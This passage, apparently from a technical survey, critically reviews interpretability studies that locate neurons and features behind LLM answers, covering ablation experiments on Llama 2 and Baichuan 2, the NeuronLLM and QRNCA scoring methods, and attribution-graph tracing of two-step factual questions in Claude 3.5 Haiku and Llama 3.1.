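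Chen and colleagues seem to have tested each set of neurons on the same question they used to find it, so a large effect shows only that the neurons matter for that question. To show that they matter for biology in general, the team would have to change them while the model answers other biology questions. The language results have the same problem. A neuron found with the Russian version of the Lavrov question could be tied to Russian, to Lavrov or to birthplaces. Asking the same question in French would help separate these possibilities.

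### Is zero the same as "off"?

Doubling an activation, like zero ablation, can put the model into an unusual state, especially if the activation is already high. Zero ablation may not even switch a neuron off, because many neurons normally have negative activations, which may also carry information.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. They selected neurons that were highly active in one language and changed their activations while the model answered reading-comprehension questions. In Mistral Nemo, setting the Vietnamese neurons to zero left the share of exactly right answers at 39%, but setting them to the 10th percentile of their normal activations reduced it to 0%. Mondal and colleagues argue that setting a neuron to zero doesn't really switch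 it off. But holding many neurons at a low value on every token is also unusual, so the drop may partly reflect general damage to the model.

Random controls help to detect such damage, and some models need them more than others. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors* reports an experiment with questions that require two facts, in which the researchers set the knowledge neurons for both facts to zero. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) gives these shares of previously right answers that became wrong:

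| Model | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.9% | 25.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.3% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.6% | 3.7% |

In Llama 2, random neurons caused a substantial part of the effect. Chen and colleagues' random sets had almost no effect, so such general damage is less of a concern in their experiment.

### Regions on a map of the model

To look for regions where these neurons cluster, Chen and colleagues mapped Llama 2 for each subject and language, with a row for each of the 32 layers and a column for each of the 11,008 neurons in a layer. The subject maps had bright spots in layers 10 to 15, while the language neurons were more scattered. Across both sets of questions, most of the neurons were in layers 15 to 18 and around layer 30.

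Only the vertical axis of these maps is meaningful, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling them together with their weights would not change the model's outputs. A bright spot shows that one or a few neurons recurred in many questions on a subject, but neighbouring neurons need not have anything in common.

The subjects shared more neurons with each other than the languages did, and related subjects such as biology and geography shared the most. This overlap makes it harder to argue that the model stores each subject separately.

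The middle-layer neurons had no clear meaning when the team projected them onto the vocabulary. The top tokens included fragments and foreign words such as "archivi", "Kontrola" and "Einzeln". These neurons may still contribute to the answer indirectly. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) distinguishes value neurons, which directly promote the answer's token, from query neurons, which activate value neurons in later layers. In Llama 7B, the value neurons were all in deep layers, and setting the top ten to zero cut the right answer's average probability from 21.5% to 9.2%. Some of Llama 2's middle-layer neurons may be query neurons. A circuit built from neurons could show which later neurons they activate, but QRNCA's ranked list does not.

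### Predicting answers from a subject's neurons

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a subject's neurons are enough to predict the right answer. They pooled the neurons from all questions on the subject. Then, for each new MMLU question, they computed how much each option letter's probability would rise if those neurons became slightly more active, and chose the letter with the largest total increase.

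| Subject | Prediction from neurons | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Chemistry | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Geography | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The numbers are close, but each subject had only about 20 questions, so the difference in chemistry is about one question. The questions were also easy, because the team replaced the wrong options with options from other subjects. A biology question about the energy from electrons might offer "produce ATP" alongside "distance decay" from geography and "200 cm" from physics. A model can often answer such a question by recognising which option sounds like biology.

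The prediction also depends on all the model's other components, because the researchers have to run the whole model to compute how the selected neurons affect each letter. Chen and colleagues compared the method only with random guessing and the full model, not with random neurons, so it is unclear how much the selected neurons contribute.

### Subjects and languages in newer models

Later studies find that a neuron's importance depends on the kind of text, but their findings on school subjects conflict. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compares the 500 most active neurons in each layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct across 14 subjects. Related subjects shared more of these neurons, and the differences between subjects were clearest in the middle layers, which fits the Llama 2 findings. Amplifying a subject's neurons improved overall accuracy but lowered it on some subjects.

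*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) looked for neurons that are active mainly for one of four broad subject groups in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. A neuron with no preference would have 25% of its activity in each group. None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% in one group. When they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code instead, 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons passed that threshold.

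Ablation showed the same contrast between languages and subjects. Zeroing the 2% of neurons most selective for one language badly damaged predictions in that language and hardly affected the others. Zeroing subject neurons did somewhat selective damage, though the researchers call it flat. Beyond the effect of zeroing random neurons, accuracy fell by 12 to 18 percentage points in the subject itself and by 3 to 8 points in others. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training text. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, while biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar. This could also explain why the languages overlapped less than the subjects in Llama 2.

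They measured activity on the question text without the options because, in a pilot experiment with full multiple-choice prompts, the activations at the final position grouped by the letter the model was about to output and not by subject. QRNCA has to filter out the same kind of signal.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, report task-specific neurons in all seven models they tested, including Qwen3, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3. They ranked neurons by the quick estimate, activation times slope, and set the top 0.5% to zero. In four models, this lowered accuracy on most tasks at once. When they spared the neurons shared by all seven tasks, accuracy fell mainly on the task used to find the neurons they still set to zero.

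This is less clear evidence of stored knowledge than it seems. Zeroing all the selected neurons in Qwen3 8B, before any were spared, lowered its accuracy on PIQA from 78.8% to 0%. PIQA questions have two options, so a model that had only lost its knowledge would guess and get about 50%. Qwen3 8B must have stopped giving usable answers, so some of these neurons probably help it answer in the required format. Even the unmodified models seem to have had trouble with the format. On a set of Swiss law questions, Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 14.2% to 43.6% when Onami and colleagues set random neurons to zero.

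The evidence for specialisation by broad ability is stronger. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning or physical reasoning. For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activations with values from a similar prompt that had a different answer, and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on tasks of other kinds. Unlike the Llama 2 study, this one tested the neurons on new material, but it doesn't show that physics and biology have separate neurons.

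QRNCA was originally meant to find the neurons behind long answers, and the four-option format may be the biggest problem for that aim. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied six models, including Qwen3.6 and GLM-4.7-Flash, that split each MLP into many smaller ones and use only a few of them per token. They compared the most important neurons for multiple-choice questions with those for written answers in the same field or language. The two sets overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 67% between two multiple-choice samples and 61% between two samples of written answers. If Llama 2 is similar, many of the neurons that help it choose the letter for "produce ATP" play little part when it explains the process in writing. Researchers could check this by setting QRNCA's neurons to zero while the model answers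 the same questions in full sentences.

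## Llama 2 and Baichuan 2: neurons that raise and neurons that lower accuracy

QRNCA, the method Chen and colleagues used on Llama 2, keeps only neurons that raise the right letter's probability. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuronLLM, a method for finding both "good neurons", which raise that probability, and "bad neurons", which lower it. The idea comes from biology, where some brain pathways promote a movement and others suppress it.

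They also find two faults in earlier ways of scoring neurons. A neuron can raise the right and wrong options together, so a high score doesn't show that it helps the model choose between them. And a model can pick the right letter by luck, in which case neurons that have little to do with knowing the answer get high scores.

### Two ways to measure the right letter's probability

To see how a neuron can raise all the options together, take the corn question with B as the answer. Suppose the exponentiated logits are 2 for B, 1 each for A, C and D, and 5 for all other tokens combined. B's probability is then 2/10, or 20%. Now a neuron adds 1 to the logits of all four letters, which multiplies their exponentials by 2.72:

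| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of B over the whole vocabulary | 20% | 29% |
| Probability of A over the whole vocabulary | 10% | 15% |
| B's share among the four letters | 40% | 40% |

QRNCA's score depends on the first row, so this neuron looks helpful, although the model is no better at telling B from A. NeuronLLM uses the last row:

$$S_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B} + e^{z_C} + e^{z_D}}$$

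Here $z$ stands for the logits and $c$ is the right letter. Anything that raises all four logits equally cancels out, as in the net effects Lieberum and colleagues computed for Chinchilla.

Li, Pang and colleagues also found this fault in practice. On 300 questions about the types of names in a text, they tried to suppress the right option with each method's neurons. The probabilities of all four options fell together on 272 questions with QRNCA's neurons and on 47 with NeuronLLM's good and bad neurons. When they tried to raise the right option instead, all four rose together on only 19 questions with QRNCA and 2 with NeuronLLM, so the problem mainly affects suppression.

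### From five questions to 200 neurons

NeuronLLM needs only five questions from a task:

1. Turn each question into a prompt with instructions, one solved example and four options. Make three versions with the options in different orders.
2. Score every MLP neuron on each version with integrated gradients, using $S_c$ as the output, and add up the three scores.
3. For each question, put the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons in a good set and the 5,000 lowest-scoring ones in a bad set.
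4. Discard ambiguous neurons, which are in the good set for one question and in the bad set for another.
5. Add up each remaining neuron's scores over the questions where it made either set. Keep the top 100 as good neurons and the bottom 100 as bad ones.

The three versions are meant to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. A model that guesses gets a single version right 25% of the time, but all three only 1.6% of the time. However, the procedure adds a neuron's scores across the versions without checking that they agree, so a neuron that scores 3, 0 and 0 has the same total as one that scores 1 on each. The procedure also discards ambiguous neurons, but this only catches disagreement between questions, not between versions of the same question.

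As with QRNCA, three versions of a question can't put the right option under all four letters. Suppose the letters have equal shares of the probability and a neuron slightly raises B on every question. Its score is then proportional to 3 when B is right and to −1 when another letter is right, so the scores would cancel over all four letters. If the three versions put the right option under three different letters, the total is 1 when B is one of them and −3 when it isn't. A neuron that raises the same letter on every question can therefore look good or bad depending on how the options were shuffled, although this should partly average out over five questions.

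### Changing 100 neurons

Li, Pang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B and 13B and on Baichuan 2 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Baichuan. The four tasks were identifying the type of a name (such as a person or an organization), dividing a sentence into phrases, judging the sentiment of a film review, and answering commonsense questions. Each task had 100 test questions in three versions. The team chose 50 that Llama 2 7B could answer and 50 that it couldn't, so that accuracy had room to rise or fall.

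To enhance a model, they doubled the activations of good neurons and set bad neurons to zero. To degrade it, they did the opposite. They changed 100 neurons in total, or about 0.03% of the MLP neurons in the 7B models. For Llama 2 7B, average accuracy fell by 51.4% when degraded and rose by 16.7% when enhanced. These are relative changes. Together with the original accuracies, they give roughly these averages:

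| Model | Original | Degraded | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 26% | 63% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 61% | 27% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60% | 40% | 66% |

Random neurons had almost no effect. In Llama 2 7B, using them to enhance the model raised accuracy by 0.7%, and using them to degrade it did not lower accuracy.

Lowering a model's accuracy is much easier than raising it. Llama 2 7B started at 54%, which is 29 points above guessing and 46 points below a perfect score. It lost nearly all of those 29 points when neurons were changed to lower accuracy, but gained only about 9 points when they were changed to raise it. A stricter measure, which counts a question as understood if the model gets at least two of its three versions right, fell from 50% to about 17%, close to the 16% expected from independent guesses. Changing more neurons hardly made the model worse. On commonsense questions,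 the relative drop was 50.3% with 100 neurons and 52.7% with 500.

A drop in accuracy to chance shows that the model needs these neurons or cannot work with them in the wrong state. It does not show whether the model needs them to recognise the right option or only to output that option's letter.

### Truth neurons

One of NeuronLLM's competing methods has a similar ambiguity. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that make a model prefer true answers on any subject. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 790 questions designed to elicit misconceptions and other falsehoods from models. Each question had one true and one false option, labelled A and B in random order.

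Each neuron's result was its integrated-gradients score for the true option's letter minus its score for the false option's letter. A neuron that raises the true letter and lowers the false one gets a high result, and a neuron that does the reverse gets a negative one. If a neuron raises both or lowers both, the result depends on which effect is larger.

The team used only questions that the model answered correctly. On half of them, they looked for neurons that stood out on at least 40% of the questions. On the other half, they tested whether those neurons' average difference was above zero, so that they didn't select and test neurons on the same data. Finally, they set the remaining neurons to zero. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA for four of the six models:

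| Model | Neurons set to zero | Original | Truth neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2% | 43.3% | 62.1% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9% | 49.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7% | 58.6% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8% | 49.4% | 51.4% |

The random control shows that zeroing 37 arbitrary neurons does not do the same damage to Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so 43.3% suggests the model began to favour the false answers or sometimes failed to give a valid letter. Li, Cao and colleagues set the selection threshold by hand for each model, partly because zeroing too many neurons harmed the model's ability to follow instructions.

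It is much less certain that these neurons encode truth. Zeroing them also lowered accuracy on MMLU in five of the six models, which the team takes as evidence that they represent truth in general. But MMLU also requires the model to answer with a letter, and a neuron that helps match letters to options would pass the same tests. The OLMo 2 7B results give some reason to suspect that the neurons do this matching. The model was already close to chance on TruthfulQA, so zeroing its 655 neurons hardly changed its accuracy there, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 50.8% to 28.1%. A test without option letters, such as checking whether the model rates true statements as more likely than false ones, would help separate the two explanations.

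Subtracting the wrong option's score also only partly corrects for neurons that raise every option. In the corn example, the gap between B and A grows from 10 to 15 percentage points, although B's share among the letters stays at 40%. NeuronLLM's score for such a neuron is zero.

Li, Pang and colleagues compared the scoring rules on their four tasks, after adapting the older methods to add up scores over the same five questions. The fairest comparison uses only good neurons, since the older methods don't look for bad ones. This is the average relative drop in accuracy after zeroing 100 of them:

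| Neurons chosen by | Llama 2 7B | Baichuan 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronLLM | 42.1% | 46.0% | 22.8% |
| Truth Neurons | 34.6% | 16.3% | 4.6% |
| QRNCA | 30.3% | 18.7% | 4.0% |

NeuronLLM does best in all three models, which is good evidence for scoring the right letter against the other options.

### Good neurons, bad neurons and both

The team also changed good neurons alone, bad neurons alone, and mixtures of the two, always 100 in total. These are the average relative changes:

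| | Good only | Bad only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, degraded | 42.1% | 44.6% | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, enhanced | 14.3% | 10.8% | 16.7% |
| Baichuan 2 7B, degraded | 46.0% | 28.9% | 54.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B, enhanced | 19.3% | 19.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, degraded | 22.8% | 26.0% | 33.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, enhanced | 7.9% | 3.7% | 9.2% |

In the Llama models, doubling bad neurons lowers accuracy about as much as zeroing good ones. Zeroing bad neurons raises accuracy, so a method that identifies only good neurons misses part of what determines the answer.

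The evidence that the two groups work best together is weaker. The team tried eleven mixes, from all good neurons to all bad ones in steps of 10%, and reported the best. Because the eleven include each group alone, the best mix can hardly do worse than either. On sentiment questions, Llama 2 7B's best mix did only as well as bad neurons alone. Choosing among eleven results also favours whichever mix happens to suit the test questions. It would be better to choose the mix on one set of questions and test it on another.

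### Shared and task-specific neurons

Some neurons turned up in the good sets, or in the bad sets, of more than one task. When the team changed 100 of these shared neurons, accuracy changed on all four tasks:

| Average relative change | Llama 2 7B | Baichuan 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded with shared neurons | 38.5% | 53.0% | 14.5% |
| Degraded with each task's own list | 51.4% | 54.2% | 33.0% |
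| Enhanced with shared neurons | 11.2% | 18.9% | 5.4% |
| Enhanced with each task's own list | 16.7% | 22.8% | 9.2% |

In Baichuan, the shared neurons lower accuracy almost as much as the neurons chosen for each task, so most of that effect isn't specific to the task. The tasks have little in common except English text and four lettered options, so some shared neurons may help the model match letters to options, which would raise their $S_c$. The shared neurons tend to be in later layers, which fits this explanation because Olmo also raises the right letter's logit there. Others may be important for almost everything the model does. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* reports that many open models have a tiny set of highly active neurons whose removal makes the model's behaviour collapse across tasks.

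When the team excluded the shared neurons and refilled each list to 100, lowering accuracy on one task mostly didn't harm the others, but raising it sometimes improved another task too. Li, Pang and colleagues suggest, as an untested intuition, that some abilities are too weak for a second task to use until the intervention strengthens them, so removing these weak abilities wouldn't harm that task.

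The number of influential neurons that tasks share varies widely between models. Onami and colleagues selected the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 selected neurons were shared by all seven tasks, compared with 316 of 5,529 in Qwen3 8B and none of 1,305 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

### Do bad neurons inhibit the task?

A neuron can score low without having the role that the comparison with biology suggests, which is to hold a task back. The shares of the four letters add up to 1, so any neuron that raises a wrong option's share lowers the right one's. When a model gets a question wrong, the neurons that led it to the wrong answer will all look bad, even if they are useful on other questions. Every ranking also has a bottom 100, so the method would return a list of bad neurons for any model.

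An experiment on Llama 2 7B supports the view that bad neurons can serve other tasks. The team took larger sets of task-specific neurons, used them to enhance one task, and measured the effect on the other:

| Neurons used for enhancement | Sentiment accuracy | Commonsense accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: 720 good, 480 bad | +10.7% | −11.8% |
| Commonsense: 100 good, 400 bad | −18.3% | +10.7% |

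Li, Pang and colleagues conclude that the same neurons can help one task and harm another. This is plausible, but they doubled 100 neurons and zeroed 400 others at the same time. Sentiment accuracy may have dropped because the zeroed neurons are useful for sentiment, or because doubling the others interferes with it. Changing the two groups separately would settle this, ideally with random groups of the same sizes for comparison.

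The effect also appears on questions without answer options. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 2 7B and 13B for neurons tied to one kind of fact, such as who runs a company. They zeroed 3,000 of these neurons at a time and tested the models on new questions. Accuracy usually fell on the same kind of fact but sometimes rose on others. In the 7B model, answers about people's mothers improved when they zeroed the neurons for any of five other kinds of fact. Each kind had 50 test questions, so some of the smaller gains may be noise. The effect was stronger in the 7B model than in the 13B model, possibly because a smaller model has less room to keep different facts apart.

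Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, also explain harmful neurons as mechanisms that are useful on other data. They used ten questions to find the neurons that contributed most to the model's prediction, right or wrong. They then removed a share of these neurons from one layer, choosing the layer and the share by accuracy on the same ten questions. MMLU accuracy rose from 44.9% to 49.7% in Llama 2 7B Chat, from 63.5% to 66.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 70.2% to 74.6% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Removing random neurons did not help. The smallest share they tried was 5%, or about 550 neurons in a layer of Llama 2 7B, so their intervention is much broader than NeuronLLM's. The results show that prominent neurons can be harmful on a benchmark, but the gains could also come from removing a preference for certain letters.

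A neuron may also lower the right letter's share because it makes the model less confident. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in the last layer of several models, including Llama 2 7B, that write almost nothing towards any token. They make the residual stream longer, and the final rescaling then shrinks all logits. Suppose such a neuron halves the logits of the four letters:

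| Logit of the right letter | Highest wrong logit | Other two logits | Right letter's share before | Share after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 48% |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 10% | 17% |

The neuron would look bad on questions the model gets right and good on questions it gets wrong. NeuronLLM should discard it as ambiguous if the five questions include both kinds, but might keep it as a bad neuron if the model gets all five right. Such neurons can't explain most of NeuronLLM's results, because changing the bad neurons altered many answers, and shrinking all logits together doesn't change which letter has the highest logit.

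To show that a bad neuron opposes a good one, researchers would have to trace the connection between them. If the bad neuron counteracts the good one's signal, it should subtract more as that signal grows, like the opposing components that Ahmad and colleagues measured. Li, Pang and colleagues changed the neurons in groups and did not trace connections between them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows that such tracing is possible by following circuits from neuron to neuron.

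NeuronLLM's lists may also be less complete for newer models. Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 date from 2023, and the method searches only their MLPs. When Onami and colleagues also searched the parts of attention heads, they found the most influential units mostly in the middle MLPs of Gemma 3 12B, but concentrated in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B.

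## Tracing a question that needs two facts

Researchers have learned more about how a model works out the content of an answer by studying open-ended questions than by studying multiple-choice ones. Typically, the model completes a sentence such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The prompt offers no options, so the model has to produce "Austin" itself.

Answering the question requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The prompt does not mention Texas, so any signal for "Texas" inside the model has to come from the model's own knowledge. A model that answers the same question with a letter may use the same two facts to recognise the right option. It may also recognise "Austin" as right without first producing it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to do with the colour of a banana.

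### A copy of the model built from features

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked with a replacement model, which keeps Claude's attention heads but uses 30 million learned features in place of its MLP neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it can replace the MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it with two equations:

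$$a^{\ell} = \operatorname{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the sum of contributions from features in that layer and all earlier layers, so a single feature can write to many layers. Training rewards accurate predictions and few active features. For Claude, an average of 235 features were active per token, and the predictions had a normalised error of 21.7%.

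By itself, a replacement model is not accurate enough to explain the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt. They add whatever the features missed as error nodes, which nobody can interpret, and hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The correction guarantees exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

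### Links between features

With those values fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its link to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, including those through attention heads. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" gets its input from three others:

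| Source | Activation | $w$ | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Say a capital | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dallas | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Texas supplies 1.8 of the feature's total input of 2.9, or 62%. But if the feature's threshold is 1.5, removing Texas switches the feature off completely, because only 1.1 is left. The links show where a feature's input comes from on one prompt, but not exactly what would happen if a source were removed.

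An attribution graph contains all these links, from the prompt's tokens through the features to the logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each link, scale each node's inputs to add up to 1, and collect the results in a matrix $N$. The influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is then

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

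If Dallas supplies 70% of the input to Texas in the example, its influence on the Austin feature is 0.7 × 0.62 through Texas plus 0.10 directly, or about 0.53. The researchers drop nodes with little influence on the output. With the usual settings, about a tenth of the nodes remain, and they explain 20% less of the behaviour than the full set.

Finally, Lindsey and colleagues label the remaining features and group related ones by hand, for example into a "Texas" group. Because this is subjective, they fix the labels and groups before testing them.

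The graph describes the replacement model, so its links are only hypotheses about Claude. To test them, the researchers change a group of features in Claude itself and check whether other groups and the output change as predicted. They often have to push features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is a stronger change than ablation. They also keep the attention patterns fixed, so the tests don't measure any effect on where the heads attend.

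### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capital cities. The Texas features and these "say a capital" features together promote "Austin".

Suppressing these groups one at a time had the predicted effects. When the Dallas features were suppressed, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly changed the Texas features. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led Claude to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

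Next, they asked the same question about Oakland to find features for California. When they activated these features on the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence for the intermediate step than suppression alone, because general damage could make Claude name some wrong city but is unlikely to make it name the capital of the state whose features they activated. The swap also worked with places that are not US states, though some of these needed a stronger intervention.

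Besides the two-step route, the graph has direct positive links from Dallas features to Austin features, so Claude partly uses a shortcut that skips Texas. It may have learned this shortcut because texts often mention the two cities together. A right answer therefore doesn't prove that a model combined two facts, and the same is true for multiple-choice questions. If the options were Austin, Sacramento, Phoenix and Denver, an association between Dallas and Austin would be enough to pick the right one.

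Cities that are closer to another state's capital would make a better test. Fall River is in Massachusetts but much nearer to Providence, the capital of Rhode Island, than to Boston. A shortcut based on association might favour Providence, while the two-step route leads to Boston.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a late feature that lowers the logit of "Austin" when it is the likely next word. They suspect that such features regulate confidence. Chinchilla's late MLPs similarly lowered the logit of whichever token ranked highest.

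### A diagnosis and the rate of success

A medical question gave a similar result. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never named the condition, but features for it were active. Their strongest input was pregnancy, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. The graph had shown weaker features for that alternative.

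Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples from the cases where their method worked. It gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model computed. Their Dallas graph shows that Claude can combine two facts internally, but not how often it does.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The study traced 100 such questions, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini grouped the features and found a group for the intermediate step in 97 graphs. In two of the other three, the features were present but GPT-5 mini missed them. The labels alone are weak evidence, because GPT-5 mini was given each question, which indicated the group to expect. But setting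 the groups' activations to zero lowered the right answer's probability, and doubling them raised it.

Doubling also helped on questions that Gemma had gotten wrong. In those cases, Gemma had often found the right state or country but failed to get from it to the right capital, or had represented the state or country too weakly. Most of the studies of option letters left out questions the model got wrong, so they could not distinguish between kinds of failure in this way.

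### Circuits made of raw neurons

Tracing neurons directly would avoid training a replacement, but many researchers consider neurons a poor unit because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Neuron activations are also rarely exactly zero, which makes it hard to tell when a neuron is active. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, graphs built from neurons did clearly worse than those built from transcoder features.

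*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper from Transluce and Stanford, attributes much of this poor reputation to how earlier studies made the comparison. Some used the entries of an MLP's output vector as "neurons", but those entries mix contributions from all the neurons in the layer. Using the activations of individual neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

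They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. RelP holds the attention weights, the rescaling factor and the nonlinear part of each MLP's gate fixed at their values on the current prompt, treating them as constant multipliers. A neuron's score is its activation times the slope of the output with respect to that activation. With a second prompt for comparison, the score uses the change in activation between the two prompts instead of the activation itself.

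The gated MLPs need one more correction because their neurons multiply two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose these are $2x$ and $3x$. Their product is $6x^2$, with slope $12x$. At $x = 1$, the product is 6, but input times slope gives 12, so the method would count every contribution twice. RelP halves the slope at each such product so that the scores add up properly from layer to layer.

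To compare units, the team used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". They kept the highest-scoring units and replaced the others with their average activations. A circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two, and Llama has 458,752 neurons at each position. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features needed about as many units.

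The result does not show that neurons match the features used for Claude, since those come from a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compared such features with neurons, but they selected neurons by activation rather than by attribution score. The most active neurons can matter little, as in BERT, so the comparison may have underrated neurons. Running RelP and a cross-layer transcoder on the same model and prompts would settle whether neurons match these features.

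The links between neurons are also far less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the team needed about 100,000 links to exceed 80% faithfulness.

### The Dallas question in Llama

The same team traced 50 questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the question about Dallas, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. The researchers picked 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

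These are the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. The team knew those categories when they chose 23 neurons out of 257, which makes the agreement less striking. The interventions are more convincing, because changing each group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name capitals of other states. However, the team chose the strength of the change separately for each group.

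Changing just one neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron, 8079 in layer 23, belongs to the "say a capital" group and responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. So Llama had computed the state, and this neuron was needed to get from the state to the capital.

According to the paper's list, 13 of the 23 neurons, including this one, have the relevant meaning when their activation is negative. This supports Mondal and colleagues' point that negative activations can carry information, and it poses a problem for methods that treat zero as the lowest activation.

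Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, later automated the grouping. They cluster neurons that depend on the same parts of the prompt and push the output in the same direction, and language models then describe each cluster. Most clusters had little effect on the Dallas answer when set to zero, but three stood out:

| Cluster set to zero | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
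| First token of a capital city | Texas 93.4% |
| Dallas and Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| Against southern capitals | Austin 98.4% |

The first cluster again leaves Llama with the intermediate fact. In the third row, "Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of a neighbouring state, so the output is still a capital but the state is less certain. Austin keeps more than half of the probability there, either because other neurons also represent Texas or because Llama has a shortcut like Claude's.

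### Features and neurons compared

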